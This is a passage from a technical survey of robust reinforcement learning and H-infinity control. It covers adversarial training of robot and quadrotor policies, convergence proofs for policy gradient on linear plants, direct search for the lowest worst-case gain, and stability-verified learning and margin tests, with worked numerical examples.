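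Under continuous random forces of up to 100 newtons, the policy trained with a learned adversary but no constraint failed immediately on every terrain. The full method matched or outperformed the policy trained on random forces. Long and colleagues then trained a new adversary against each finished policy. The other three policies failed at the first attack, while the full method withstood many.

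In a harder task, the robot walked on its hind legs and received pushes of 100 to 150 newtons, two to three times the largest force in training. It fell less often than a robot trained with random forces. The policies also ran on two real robots, which climbed stairs and withstood kicks and collisions with heavy objects.

Despite its derivation, η is not an attenuation level. A walking robot never follows its commanded speed perfectly, so C is positive even when nobody pushes the robot, and no finite η can satisfy the bound for very weak forces. This problem does not arise in H-infinity control, because a system at rest stays at rest without a disturbance. The proof also requires the step condition to hold in every state the robot visits, whereas training enforces it only on average, under the forces of one learned adversary.

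Long and colleagues cite Morimoto and Doya for the small-gain condition, but that condition applies to the energy ratio and does not carry over to the ratio Long and colleagues use. They also randomized friction, motor strength, joint gains and delays during training. Pinto and colleagues had hoped to avoid having to list such parameters.

Lee and Lee (2025), in *Robust Deterministic Policy Gradient for Disturbance Attenuation*, brought back the squared price. The policy minimises, and the adversary maximises, the discounted total of

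cost − γ²|w|²

During training, the algorithm raises γ when its estimate of this total is positive and lowers γ when it is negative. If the total is zero or less, the discounted cost is at most γ² times the discounted energy of the disturbance, but only for the disturbance that this adversary produces. An adversary that has learned little also yields a low total, so the algorithm lowers γ even though the true worst-case gain is unchanged.

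The cost also contains a constant bonus for every step in flight, which can offset sizeable tracking errors. The bound therefore limits the errors less tightly than a bound on |z|² would.

Lee and Lee tested the method on a simulated quadrotor that followed three paths in random wind. They trained the other methods in winds of up to 5 metres per second, because those methods had failed to learn in stronger wind. The table compares the method's position errors on the first path with those of DDPG, the most accurate of the other methods.

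| Largest wind speed, m/s | Robust method, error in metres | DDPG, error in metres |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| 15 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| 20 | 0.22 | 0.37 |

The robust policy was less accurate in light wind but much more accurate in strong wind, as one would expect from H-infinity theory. It had the lowest total cost in all 12 combinations of path and wind.

Lee and Lee also report the average ratio of cost to disturbance energy, which they call an average H-infinity norm. The robust method had the lowest ratio in 11 of the 12 cases. The exception was the first path in the strongest wind, where its ratio was 140 and DDPG's was 77. However, an average over random winds is weak evidence about the worst case. On the first path, the robust method's ratio was 247 in the lightest wind and 59 at 15 metres per second, probably because some cost remains even in still air.

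### Adversaries that win too easily

Other repairs set aside the gain bound and are meant to keep the adversary from making the task impossible. *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2022) changed both the order of moves and the adversary's aim. In a Stackelberg game, one player commits first and the other responds. The order is the same in Başar's H-infinity game and in practice, where a policy is fixed before it faces real conditions.

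The policy's update therefore anticipates how the adversary will respond. If θ and ψ are the parameters of the two networks and ψ*(θ) is the adversary's best response, the policy follows the gradient

dJ/dθ = ∂J/∂θ + (dψ*/dθ) ∂J/∂ψ

RARL uses only the first term. The second term requires the adversary's best response to vary smoothly with the policy. In the tank example with an energy penalty, the response is smooth because the worst inflow is proportional to x + u. With a limit on the inflow, the worst inflow jumps from one limit to the other at the best control input, so the derivative does not exist there. The method also needs second derivatives, which take a lot of computation for large networks.

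To limit conservatism, Huang and colleagues gave the adversary the objective

κ × (−reward of the policy) + (1 − κ) × (best reward achievable in the same environment)

A third network, trained in the same environment, estimates the best achievable reward. The adversary is the same as RARL's when κ = 1, and when κ = 0.5 it maximises regret, as in regret-optimal control.

In a simulated motorway task, a car had to merge while the adversary controlled another car's acceleration. With the usual objective, the adversary learned within about 20 iterations to block the lane, and the policy learned only to drive to the end of the ramp. At κ = 0.5, the policy learned to merge and then immediately move to the far lane. This policy kept a high reward across the tested range of the other driver's aggressiveness.

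In a second test, the adversary delayed a lunar lander's commands by up to 10 steps. Force-based adversaries do not represent this kind of error directly. The Stackelberg policy did better than its rivals at fixed delays of 0 to 3 steps, but every method scored poorly at longer delays. Setting κ to 0.4 or 0.5 worked well, while 0.6 and 1 produced overly cautious policies. This narrow range has to be found by trial, much like the range of useful γ in H-infinity design.

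Two recent methods concentrate on the critic, whose estimates become unreliable as the adversary keeps changing. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *UACER*, trained several critics in parallel and used

average of the critics + b × (their standard deviation)

where b shrinks during training. Early on, this favours actions about which the critics disagree, and later it approaches a plain average.

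Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*, instead penalized disagreement between two critics. They argue that a fallen robot learns little, so their method, RACER, also lowers the adversary's reward when the robot is in a risky state, such as when its torso is too low. This reduces the adversary's incentive to knock the robot down.

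Both methods build on QARL, an earlier variant of RARL that begins with a less rational adversary. After training, the researchers froze each policy and trained a new adversary against it. The table gives the rewards against this new adversary on DeepMind Control Suite tasks, averaged over five training runs.

| Method | Cart-pole swing-up | Walker-Run | Hopper-Hop | Cheetah-Run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
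| RARL | 107 | 258 | 14 | 268 |
| QARL | 111 | 254 | 9 | 293 |
| UACER | 335 | 342 | 97 | 313 |
| RACER | not tested | 300 | not tested | 310 |

UACER's gains on the first three tasks are large. RACER improved on QARL by less, and RACER's comparison leaves out UACER, which scored higher on both tasks the two have in common. On another task, Hopper-Stand, RACER averaged 190 against RARL's 153, but this difference is weak evidence because the standard deviation was 191 over five runs.

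An attack by a newly trained adversary is a harder test than a sweep over masses, because the adversary can search for the policy's weaknesses. It gives only a lower bound on the possible damage, since a better adversary might do more. The attack also depends on the force limit, which in UACER's tests is 0.005 for the cart-pole and 1.0 for the other robots. Wu and colleagues tuned these limits to challenge the policy without making training collapse, so the limits reflect what the algorithm can withstand during training. An engineer would still have to find out how they compare with the errors of a real machine.

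## Adversarial training tested on linear systems, from 2019 on

When adversarial training fails on a simulated robot, the cause could be the networks, the sampling or the training scheme, and there is no known correct policy to compare with. For linear plants with quadratic costs, the Riccati equation gives the saddle point exactly, and the worst-case gain of any controller is easy to compute. *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Hu and Başar, 2020) used such plants to test RARL's scheme, which alternates between improving the controller and improving the adversary. The scheme drove a plant with a single state unstable even when both players had exact gradients, which ruled out sampling error as the cause.

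The adversary's payoff comes from the H-infinity game, which penalizes the energy of the disturbance instead of limiting its force as RARL does. The controller uses u = −Kx, the adversary uses w = −Lx, and training adjusts the matrices K and L. The payoff is neither convex in K nor concave in L, but under standard conditions every stationary point is a saddle point, so a method that converges to a stationary point has found the solution. It was not known whether training the two players in turn would converge.

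### Two failures in a plant with one state

The example is

x(t+1) = 2.7 x(t) − 0.45 u(t) − 0.15 w(t), with |z|² = x² + u² and γ = 1.44

Each step multiplies the state by 2.7 + 0.45K + 0.15L. Without a disturbance, the loop is stable for K between −8.22 and −3.78. The saddle point is K = −5.4957, L = 0.8834, where the factor is 0.36.

Suppose training starts from K = −4.6, which stabilizes the undisturbed plant with a factor of 0.63. The adversary starts from L = 0 and improves L while K stays fixed. The adversary's payoff from x = 1 is (1 + K² − γ²L²) / (1 − factor²).

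| L | Factor per step | Adversary's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.63 | 36.7 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 51.3 |
| 2 | 0.93 | 103 |
| 2.4 | 0.99 | 513 |
| 2.467 | 1.00 | infinite |

At L = 2.467, the edge of stability, the state neither grows nor decays. At every step, forever, the adversary's objective gains 22.2x² and loses only 12.6x² to the penalty on its disturbance. The adversary therefore has no best response to K = −4.6, and training moves L toward the edge of stability. The gradient grows without limit there, so updates with any fixed step size eventually push L past the edge. Zhang and colleagues observed this with a step size of 10⁻¹⁰.

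The scheme still fails when the controller starts from a better gain, K = −6.6. The adversary does have a best reply to this gain, L = −2.56, and finds it within 100 steps. The controller then trains for 100 steps against this fixed L, which gives the adversary a penalty of 13.6x² per step. The controller's cost per step is (1 + K²)x² minus that penalty, so once K rises above −3.55, the cost is negative and a larger state lowers it further.

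| K | Factor with the fixed adversary | Factor without a disturbance | Total cost from x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6.6 | −0.65 | −0.27 | 54.1 |
| −5 | 0.07 | 0.45 | 12.5 |
| −4 | 0.52 | 0.90 | 4.6 |
| −3.5 | 0.74 | 1.13 | −0.8 |
| −3 | 0.97 | 1.35 | −53.7 |

The cost falls towards minus infinity as K approaches −2.92, where the loop with the adversary reaches the edge of stability. Long before K reaches that value, the controller no longer stabilizes the plant by itself, and only the adversary's feedback keeps the state from growing. At the example's step size of 0.005, the controller crosses the edge of stability after roughly 70 of its 100 steps, and a smaller step size only delays this.

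RARL's robots could not fail in exactly this way, because force limits and finite episodes keep every payoff finite. But Pinto and colleagues reported that very large forces make training unstable, which is consistent with the first failure, in which the adversary is too strong for the controller's current level of robustness.

### A condition on the starting controller

To exclude the first failure, Zhang and colleagues require the starting controller to be robustly stabilizing. Their robust stability condition says that K stabilizes the undisturbed plant and that the equation

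P = Q + KᵀRK + (A − BK)ᵀP̃(A − BK), with P̃ = P + PC(γ²I − CᵀPC)⁻¹CᵀP

has a positive semidefinite solution for which γ²I − CᵀPC is positive definite. The smallest such P gives the adversary's highest payoff against K, which is xᵀPx from state x. For K = −6.6, P is 54.1. For K = −4.6 the equation has no real solution.

The condition is equivalent to a worst-case gain below γ. In the example this gain is

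0.15 √(1 + K²) / (1 − |2.7 + 0.45K|)

which equals 1.91 for K = −4.6 and 1.37 for K = −6.6. The robustly stabilizing controllers are those with K between −6.66 and −4.95, about a third of the stabilizing range.

The bounded real lemma, a standard result of control theory, turns the condition into a test that software can run. A controller K passes exactly when some positive definite P makes this matrix negative definite:

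[ Q + KᵀRK − P + (A − BK)ᵀP(A − BK)  (A − BK)ᵀPC ; CᵀP(A − BK)  CᵀPC − γ²I ]

For a given K the matrix is linear in P, so finding P is a convex problem. With K = −6.6 and P = 60 the matrix is

[ −11.07  2.43 ; 2.43  −0.72 ]

The matrix has negative diagonal entries and a positive determinant, so it is negative definite and P = 60 is a certificate for this controller. No P is a certificate for K = −4.6. The test requires the plant's matrices A, B and C.

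### The double-loop algorithm

The second failure arose because the controller trained too long against an adversary that no longer responded. The remedy by Zhang and colleagues makes the two loops unequal:

1. Hold K fixed and train the adversary, starting from L = 0, until it reaches its best reply to K.
2. Change K by a single step against that reply, then return to the first step.

Both players use the natural gradient, which divides the ordinary gradient by the correlation matrix of the states visited. For the controller this gives

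K ← K − 2η[ (R + BᵀP̃B)K − BᵀP̃A ], with η ≤ 1 / (2‖R + BᵀP̃B‖)

Zhang and colleagues proved that if the first K is robustly stabilizing, every later K is too, and the sequence converges to the saddle point. After N steps, the outer loop's error is at most proportional to 1/N, and it shrinks faster near the saddle point. The inner loop converges linearly, meaning each step removes at least a fixed fraction of the error.

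In the example, the step-size limit at K = −6.6 is 0.018. The table shows the controllers produced by taking the largest permitted step each time.

| Outer step | K | Adversary's best payoff P | Worst-case gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6.600 | 54.12 | 1.37 |
| 1 | −5.782 | 34.98 | 0.98 |
| 2 | −5.517 | 33.98 | 1.07 |
| 3 | −5.496 | 33.97 | 1.08 |

The payoff falls at every step, while the worst-case gain drops and then rises. The algorithm keeps this gain below γ = 1.44 but does not minimise it. The minimum for this plant is 0.91, at K = −6.

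For a plant with one control input, the largest permitted step is the same as a step of van der Schaft's policy iteration. The version of adversarial training that provably works on linear plants is therefore close to a method control engineers already used.

### Why each step keeps the gain bound

In LQR, the cost rises to infinity at the edge of the set of stabilizing controllers, so any method that lowers the cost in sufficiently small steps keeps the controller stabilizing. The adversarial game has no such barrier at the edge of the robustly stabilizing set. In the example, P is only 48.4 at that edge (K = −4.95), below its starting value of 54.1, so a step that lowers the cost can still violate the gain bound.

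*Derivative-Free Policy Optimization for Linear Risk-Sensitive and Robust Control Design* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) explains most clearly why natural-gradient steps avoid this. Such a step lowers P as a matrix, so the adversary's best payoff does not rise from any starting state. The matrix γ²I − CᵀPC therefore cannot shrink in any direction, so it stays positive definite. (The proof must also show that the new P exists.) An ordinary gradient step lowers only the average payoff over starting states. It may raise the payoff from one of them, and the condition can fail in that direction.

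*Policy Optimization for H2 Linear Control with H∞ Robustness Guarantee* (Zhang, Hu and Başar, 2019) minimised an average-case cost under a bound on the worst-case gain. Two of its three gradient methods kept the bound automatically. The paper called this property implicit regularization, because the algorithm behaves as if it had an added constraint on the gain.

The guarantee covers only the double loop. In simulations, Zhang and colleagues also had the controller and adversary alternate single updates or update simultaneously, and both variants usually reached the saddle point from a robustly stabilizing initialization. With several adversary updates per controller update, some runs failed even from such an initialization. Zhang and colleagues leave open which initializations these simpler schemes need.

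### Finding a robustly stabilizing start

A designer who has only a stabilizing controller can first lower its worst-case gain. Zhang and colleagues estimate the slope of the gain by computing it at two neighbouring values of K, then adjust K to reduce the gain until it is below γ. With their step size of 0.007, this takes about 55 updates starting from K = −4.6. Alternating single steps, which are easier to run than the double loop, then converged to the saddle point.

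This procedure needs values of the worst-case gain. Software computes them from a model, and several methods estimate them from experiments on a stable loop. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues had not proved that the search would always reach the target.

Another way to get a valid start is to weaken the adversary at first. At γ = 2, the controller K = −4.6 already satisfies the condition, because its gain is 1.91. The double loop then leads to K = −5.35, whose worst-case gain of 1.15 makes it a valid start for γ = 1.44. This may partly explain why QARL, which begins with a less rational adversary, trains better than RARL on some robots.

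### The reviewers' objections

NeurIPS reviewers were mostly favourable towards *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2020) but questioned how widely its results apply. One noted that globally linear dynamics are rare in practice and asked why a designer who knows the plant's matrices would not use classical robust control. Another wanted results for partial measurements and wrote that LQR is almost never used in practice because frequency-domain requirements are hard to express in it. A third considered the slow guaranteed convergence a major weakness because the faster version of the algorithm needs a model.

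Zhang and colleagues point out that w may be a nonlinear function of the state, so it can represent the error of linearising a nonlinear plant. This answers the first objection only near the target. For a pendulum, replacing sin θ with θ causes an error of 4 per cent of θ at half a radian from upright, but 100 per cent when the pendulum hangs down. A gain bound that covers the error near upright may therefore not cover the error in the hanging position.

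The objection does not weaken the negative result, because a scheme that can fail on a linear system with one state and exact gradients has no general guarantee on a nonlinear robot with noisy gradients. For the positive result, the question about classical methods is more serious, and later work partly answered it by using methods that do not need a model of the system.

### Learning from sampled runs

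The 2021 paper by Zhang and colleagues replaced exact gradients with estimates from sampled costs. The algorithm adds a small random change to the controller, trains the adversary against the changed controller, and records the total cost of a run. It estimates the gradient by averaging over many such changes. The algorithm does not use the plant's matrices, but it needs a simulator in which it can choose the disturbance.

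Estimation errors could push the controller out of the robust set. The proof therefore sets aside half of the initial controller's remaining margin for these errors and shows that, with enough samples, all later controllers stay within this allowance with high probability. The sample bound grows roughly as ε⁻⁵, where ε is the average squared size of the remaining natural gradient. Under this bound, reducing ε tenfold takes about 100,000 times as many samples, compared with 100 times for LQR, where the bound grows as ε⁻². The theorem assumes a linear plant, a run of fixed length, a fully measured state, bounded noise and a robustly stabilizing initial controller.

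Learning is also slower when the starting controller is close to the edge of the robust set. In simulations of a plant with three states, Zhang and colleagues compared two starting controllers. The smallest eigenvalue of γ²I − CᵀPC was 0.50 for the first and 0.02 for the second. They used outer steps about 12 times smaller for the second, even with exact gradients.

In *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control*, Cui, Başar and Jiang (2022) proved two results for the infinite-horizon problem. The number of inner steps needed does not grow as the outer loop proceeds; if it did, the double loop would be impractical. Small errors at every step also do not accumulate, so the algorithm ends near the optimal controller. Their data-driven version needs no model and learns from recorded states and control inputs while a Gaussian disturbance acts on the plant.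 It does not need to measure that disturbance, as earlier Q-learning methods for this game did. They also propose a way to learn a robustly stabilizing initial controller. They assume a linear plant, a fully measured state and a γ above the smallest feasible value.

### Searching directly for the lowest worst-case gain

A designer can also leave out the adversary, compute the worst-case gain J(K) of each controller K, and search for the K that minimises it. Control engineers had been developing such searches since the 2000s, but the survey *Towards a Theoretical Foundation of Policy Optimization for Learning Control Policies* (2022) notes that nobody had proved that they find the global minimum.

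The function J is awkward to minimise because it has corners, often at the optimum. In the water tank under u = −Kx, the lowest worst-case gain is 1.41, at K = 1. The slope of J is −0.71 just below K = 1 and 2.12 just above it. Because the slope does not approach zero, gradient steps of a fixed size keep jumping from one side to the other. Clarke stationarity is a more suitable criterion. It requires zero to lie in the set spanned by the slopes at nearby points, and K = 1 meets this condition because zero lies between −0.71 and 2.12.

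In *Global Convergence of Direct Policy Search for State-Feedback H∞ Robust Control*, Guo and Hu (2022) proved that every Clarke stationary point of J is a global minimum. They also showed that J goes to infinity as the controller approaches the boundary of the stabilizing set, which gives this problem a barrier that the adversarial game lacks. Both results hold for linear plants with a fully measured state, positive definite Q and R, and a disturbance that acts on every state.

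A change of variables shows why J has no bad local minima. Replacing K and P in the bounded real lemma with X = γP⁻¹ and Y = γKP⁻¹, then rearranging, makes the lemma's inequality linear in γ, X and Y, so the feasible combinations form a convex set. Along a straight line in this set from any controller to the best one, the gain bound falls at a constant rate. The line corresponds to a curve of controllers along which J must initially fall, so a controller that is not optimal cannot be stationary.

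Guo and Hu find the minimum with a method that Goldstein devised for functions with corners. It collects the slopes at all points within a distance δ of K, finds the shortest vector F in the convex set they span, and moves K by δ in the direction −F. Each move lowers J by at least δ‖F‖. If δ shrinks suitably, the controller stays stabilizing and J converges to its minimum. Finding F is difficult in practice, and the exact method needs the model. The convergence theorem does not bound how far J is from its minimum after a given number of steps.

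Guo and Hu's result supports the 2020 proposal by Zhang and colleagues to search for a robustly stabilizing initial controller. Under the result's assumptions, any controller whose gain exceeds the minimum can be changed in some direction that lowers the gain, so a suitable descent method can bring the gain below any feasible γ.

### A limit on the number of gain evaluations

Wang and Tang (2026), in *Zeroth-Order Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization with Convex Liftings*, supplied the missing rate in August 2026, with a method that uses only values of J. Each outer step looks for the K that minimises

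J(K) + m‖K − K_old‖²

where K_old is the previous controller. If m is large enough, the added term makes the problem convex near K_old. The inner loop solves it approximately by choosing a random direction z, evaluating J a small distance ν on either side of K, and using

d × [ J(K + νz) − J(K − νz) ] / (2ν) × z

as an estimate of the gradient, where d is the number of entries in K.

From any stabilizing start, the method comes within ε of the lowest possible worst-case gain after about d/ε³ evaluations, up to a constant and a logarithmic factor. Halving ε therefore takes about eight times as many evaluations. The user can set the probability that all controllers along the way remain stabilizing as close to one as desired. For comparison, Wang and Tang expect a rate of about ε⁻⁴ for a 2025 subgradient method by Watanabe, Liao and Zheng, whose theorem assumes that the controllers remain stabilizing.

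The assumptions resemble those of Guo and Hu, with the addition that every value of J must be exact. Although the algorithm does not use the plant's matrices, exact values in practice come from a model, because a gain estimated from a finite experiment always contains some error. Wang and Tang leave noisy evaluations to future work.

### Controllers with partial measurements

All these results assume that the controller sees the full state. With partial measurements, the controller needs a state of its own, as the Kalman filter does. The new difficulty is that infinitely many sets of matrices describe the same controller, because changing the coordinates of its state changes the matrices but not the behaviour. In 2023 Yujie Tang and Yang Zheng proved that a Clarke stationary controller is globally optimal if it has a nondegenerate certificate, which is a matrix P that certifies exactly the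 gain J(K) and whose block linking the plant's state to the controller's state is invertible. Their theorem did not cover nearly stationary controllers, which are all an algorithm can deliver.

Soleymani and Jaillet (2026), in *Algorithmic Optimality Guarantees for Nonsmooth H∞ Output-Feedback Policy Search*, addressed this in September 2026 for continuous-time linear plants. They choose the coordinates in which the linking block of P is the identity matrix, which selects a standard copy of each controller. Within a bounded set of such controllers that contains an optimal one, they prove

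J(K) − lowest J ≤ c × (size of the smallest slope vector at K)

where c depends on the set. A nearly stationary controller is then nearly optimal.

This inequality is not yet a complete learning method. It applies to controllers with an exact nondegenerate certificate, but Soleymani and Jaillet state that it does not prove that any particular search produces such controllers. They derive a convergence rate by also assuming a limit on how much the slopes can change within the search radius δ. Near a corner, that limit is useful only for a very small δ. In the tank's curve, for example, the slope changes by 2.8 between K = 0.999 and K = 1.001.

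Soleymani and Jaillet give a second procedure, with a full guarantee, for designers who have the model. It doubles a trial value of γ until the convex conditions have a solution, repeatedly halves the range, and then computes a stabilizing controller whose gain is within ε of the lowest. This refines the search for γ that engineers had used since the 1980s, and Soleymani and Jaillet acknowledge that classical methods already solve the problem when the model is known. If the lowest gain is 1.41 and ε is 0.001, the procedure needs at most 15 feasibility tests. For the same ε, the factor 1/ε³ alone is a billion in Wang and Tang's bound for search without gradients.

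## Stability margins and certificates for learned policies, from 2001 on

The convergence results for adversarial training apply to linear controllers. A neural network policy is not derived from a Riccati equation, and updating its weights during learning can make a stable loop unstable. While Morimoto and Doya were building the H-infinity game into reinforcement learning, Kretchmar, Young and colleagues at Colorado State University started from the stability tests of robust control. In *Robust reinforcement learning control with static and dynamic stability* (2001), they let a network learn only within a range of weights that had already passed such a test.

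### Learning inside a verified region

Kretchmar (2000), in *A Synthesis of Reinforcement Learning and Robust Control Theory*, gives the method in full. A small network runs in parallel with an existing controller. It receives the tracking error e and adds

û = V tanh(We)

to the control input, where W and V are weight matrices. The ratio of tanh's output to its input always lies between 0 and 1. Kretchmar replaces this ratio with an uncertain number in that range and treats each weight as uncertain within a range around its current value. The network then becomes a linear system with structured errors, the kind that μ-analysis handles.

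Kretchmar's first test plant is the water tank without inflow. Its level has to follow a reference that jumps at random times, and the existing controller corrects a tenth of the error at each step. With a single hidden unit and no bias term, the error between jumps follows

e(t+1) = (0.9 − rVW) e(t), with r between 0 and 1

This loop is stable for every r if VW lies between −0.1 and 1.9. The table shows how much both weights can change, by the same percentage, before their product can leave this range.

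| W | V | Largest change | Safe range of W | Safe range of V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 95% | 0.05 to 1.95 | 0.03 to 0.97 |
| 1.5 | 0.8 | 26% | 1.11 to 1.89 | 0.59 to 1.01 |
| 2.0 | 0.9 | 2.7% | 1.95 to 2.05 | 0.88 to 0.92 |

For larger plants no such formula exists, so the algorithm finds the safe range by trial and alternates between two phases:

1. Verification: test a range of weights, double or halve it until one range passes and a larger one fails, then narrow the gap to 5 per cent.
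2. Learning: train the network by an actor-critic method until an update would take some weight out of its range, then return to verification.

The safe range for the weights can change during training. For example, training can move from the first row of the table to the second, where a new test raises the upper limit on V from 0.97 to 1.01.

Testing the weights separately after each update would not be enough, because a loop can be stable at every fixed setting and still become unstable as the settings change. For example, these two matrices each describe a stable loop with both eigenvalues at 0.5:

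[ 0.5  2 ; 0  0.5 ] and [ 0.5  0 ; 2  0.5 ]

If the loop switches between them at every step, the state can grow by a factor of about 4.5 every two steps.

Verification takes a lot of computation. Each phase needs at least six stability tests, and even Kretchmar's example with one hidden unit and a one-state plant went through five phases. Matlab's μ test, the most convenient software option, assumed errors that are linear and constant in time, but a learning network is nonlinear and changes over time. Kretchmar therefore used the test only as an indicator and noted that an unstable loop could pass it.

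Integral quadratic constraints, or IQCs, gave a valid test, though a slower one. An IQC is an inequality between the input v and output w of an uncertain component. With hats for Fourier transforms and a star for the conjugate transpose, it reads

∫ [v̂ ; ŵ]* Π [v̂ ; ŵ] dω ≥ 0

The matrix Π describes what the designer knows about the component. If Π has 1 and −1 on its diagonal, the inequality means that w has no more energy than v, and the resulting stability test is the small-gain theorem. Other choices of Π can encode the fact that tanh is an odd function with a slope between 0 and 1, or that a weight changes only slowly. The test therefore uses more information than the size of the error, and software can solve it as a convex problem.

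In the tank test, the network reduced the squared tracking error over 1,000 steps from 33.20 to 11.73. Kretchmar had chosen a weak controller to leave room for improvement. A plain controller that corrects the whole error in one step would have reduced the error to about 6, assuming the level settles between jumps.

*Robust Reinforcement Learning with Static and Dynamic Stability*, by Anderson, Young and colleagues, reports tests on a simulated distillation column that differs from its model. The squared error was 0.646 with a conventional controller, 0.286 with a robust controller and 0.243 with the robust controller and a learning network. Most of the improvement came from robust design, and learning cut the error by a further 15 per cent. A network that learned without the stability constraints eventually performed equally well, but went through periods of instability while learning.

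The guarantee requires a linear model with known bounds on its error, and a controller that already stabilizes the plant. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning Control Using Integral Quadratic Constraints for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Anderson, Young and colleagues (2007) extended the analysis to networks with an internal state, which a controller needs when it can measure only part of the plant's state.

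### A near-optimal policy with almost no margin

Most reinforcement learning involves no stability test, so it can reproduce the fragile controllers of the 1970s. Venkataraman and Seiler tested this on Doyle's 1978 counterexample, with time steps of 0.1 seconds. Their policy was a linear controller with two internal states and four free parameters, which they tuned by gradient search from 30,000 random starting points.

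| | LQG optimum | Policy from gradient search |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost | 137,300 | 148,800 |
| Stable range of plant gain (nominal 1) | 0.9802 to 1.0007 | 0.9633 to 1.0109 |
| Phase margin, degrees | 0.070 | 0.331 |

The learned policy's cost is 8.3 per cent above the optimum, and the system becomes unstable if the actuator is 1.1 per cent stronger than expected. Venkataraman and Seiler computed costs and gradients exactly, so sampling error did not cause this result. A longer search would bring the policy closer to the LQG optimum, which has even smaller margins.

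Training with more process noise might seem the obvious remedy, but on this plant it makes the margins smaller. Noise from outside the loop does not imitate a wrong plant gain. (Loop transfer recovery also adds noise, but only where the control input acts.)

Venkataraman and Seiler therefore disturb the plant's gain directly. In each training run they multiply the control input by 1 + δ, where δ is a random number between −b and b. If a policy is unstable for part of this range, its cost over a very long run is infinite for those values of δ, which makes its average over all δ infinite too. With b = 0.1, a search that computed this average exactly would have to find a policy that is stable for almost every gain between 0.9 and 1.1. A search that samples a finite number of gains can still miss a narrow unstable range.

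They ran 20 searches at each of several levels of b up to 0.4 and measured the disk margin. A disk margin of m means the loop tolerates every combined change of gain and phase in a disk whose diameter runs from 1/m to m. Both the margin and the cost rose with b. A designer can therefore use b to trade performance for robustness, much like γ in H-infinity design, but b has a direct physical meaning as a percentage error in the actuator.

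The same pattern appeared in a simplified model of a flexible aircraft. Without perturbations, 25 searches found policies with costs between 0.0075 and 0.0085, close to the optimum of 0.0072, but their disk margins ranged from 1.013 to 1.31. Policies with similar rewards can thus differ greatly in robustness. Venkataraman and Seiler had no theory for how much margin a given b produces, and random gains represent only one kind of model error.

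### Measuring a margin by experiment

Venkataraman and Seiler computed these margins from the plant's equations. Turchetta, Krause and Trimpe (2019), in *Robust Model-free Reinforcement Learning with Multi-objective Bayesian Optimization*, measured them on the running system. They multiplied the policy's output by a factor to test the gain margin, and gave the policy delayed measurements to test the delay margin. In each test, they reset the system near its target and observed whether it stayed there. A binary search over a list of factors or delays finds the last stable one, so eight candidates take three tests.

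The learner uses the result as a second objective alongside the reward. It fits a statistical model to the controllers tried so far and uses the model to pick the next one with the greatest expected improvement. It then returns the controllers that no other tested controller beats on both objectives, and the user chooses among them.

Turchetta and colleagues tested this on a Furuta pendulum, in which a motor swings a horizontal arm to balance a rod at its end. They trained five controllers per method in simulation and ran each five times on the real device. The table gives the share of runs in which the rod fell.

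| Training objective | Standard | Motor noise | Sensor noise | 2 g added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 80% | 80% | 80% | 100% |
| Reward and delay margin | 32% | 20% | 20% | 84% |
| Reward and lower gain margin | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The lower gain margin probably worked better because it was less noisy to measure. Turchetta and colleagues also trained a reward-only controller and a robust one on the device itself. With 9 grams added, the reward-only controller fell in every run and the robust one never fell. With 5 grams added and noise in the motor and sensors, neither fell, but the robust controller earned less reward.

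The method has no bound on its measurement error. Each trial lasts five seconds, and a controller passes if it keeps the rod within 4 degrees of upright in the last second. If an unstable controller lets a deviation of half a degree grow by 10 per cent per second, the deviation is only 0.8 degrees after five seconds, so the controller passes. After 39 seconds the deviation exceeds 20 degrees, which counts as a fall. Turchetta and colleagues found some false passes of this kind and removed them with longer simulations. The binary search also assumes that a loop that fails at one delay fails at every longer delay, which is not true of all loops.

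### What a reward sweep can prove

Most tests of robust reinforcement learning are sweeps, in which researchers vary a mass or friction coefficient and record the reward. A single failure at an allowed value can disprove robustness. Success is evidence of robustness at the tested values, and at the values between them if the reward varies smoothly. It does not prove stability at any of these values, because a slow instability may not appear within an episode.

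The number of runs limits even the statistical conclusion. A controller that fails 45 per cent of the time has a 5 per cent chance of completing five independent runs without a failure. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 per cent takes about 300 runs without a failure, and the result applies only to conditions drawn in the same way as those tested.

A sweep over the wrong quantity, such as noise level, gives no evidence about stability margins. Doubling the variance of all the noise in Doyle's plant doubles the average cost of every stable linear controller, so a test at several noise levels would rank the LQG controller first each time, despite its tiny margins.

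### Structured model error in adversarial training

*Model-Free μ Synthesis via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Keivan, Havens and colleagues, 2021) searches for the worst combination of errors in several channels, which random changes of gain do not do. It uses an adversary that imitates structured model error. The method follows D-K iteration, which alternates between designing a controller and rescaling the signals, but replaces the equations with simulated runs.

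In their example the adversary chooses an outside disturbance d and a second signal w that stands for the error in the actuators. Its payoff is

Σ [ xᵀQx + uᵀ(R + D²)u − γ²(wᵀD²w + dᵀd) ]

The diagonal matrix D has one entry per actuator. A real actuator error can return only a limited multiple of the signal that enters it. The payoff therefore penalizes the controller for the signal it sends into the error, with weight D², and the adversary for the signal that comes out, with weight γ²D². Finding the best D prevents the adversary from shifting energy between actuators in ways no real error could.

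The algorithm first estimates the worst-case gain of the current controller. It sets γ slightly above this value, so that the controller is robustly stabilizing, and runs the double-loop method of Zhang and colleagues to find a better controller. After several rounds, it varies each entry of D slightly, measures how the gain changes, and adjusts D in the direction that reduces the gain.

To estimate the gain without a model, the algorithm applies a disturbance, records the output, reverses it in time and applies it as the next disturbance. It then reverses the resulting output back and repeats the process, which strengthens the component of the disturbance that the loop amplifies most. Runs of finite length always underestimate the gain. The water tank under LQR has a worst-case gain of 1.902, which runs of 10 steps would estimate as 1.84 and runs of 100 steps as 1.901.

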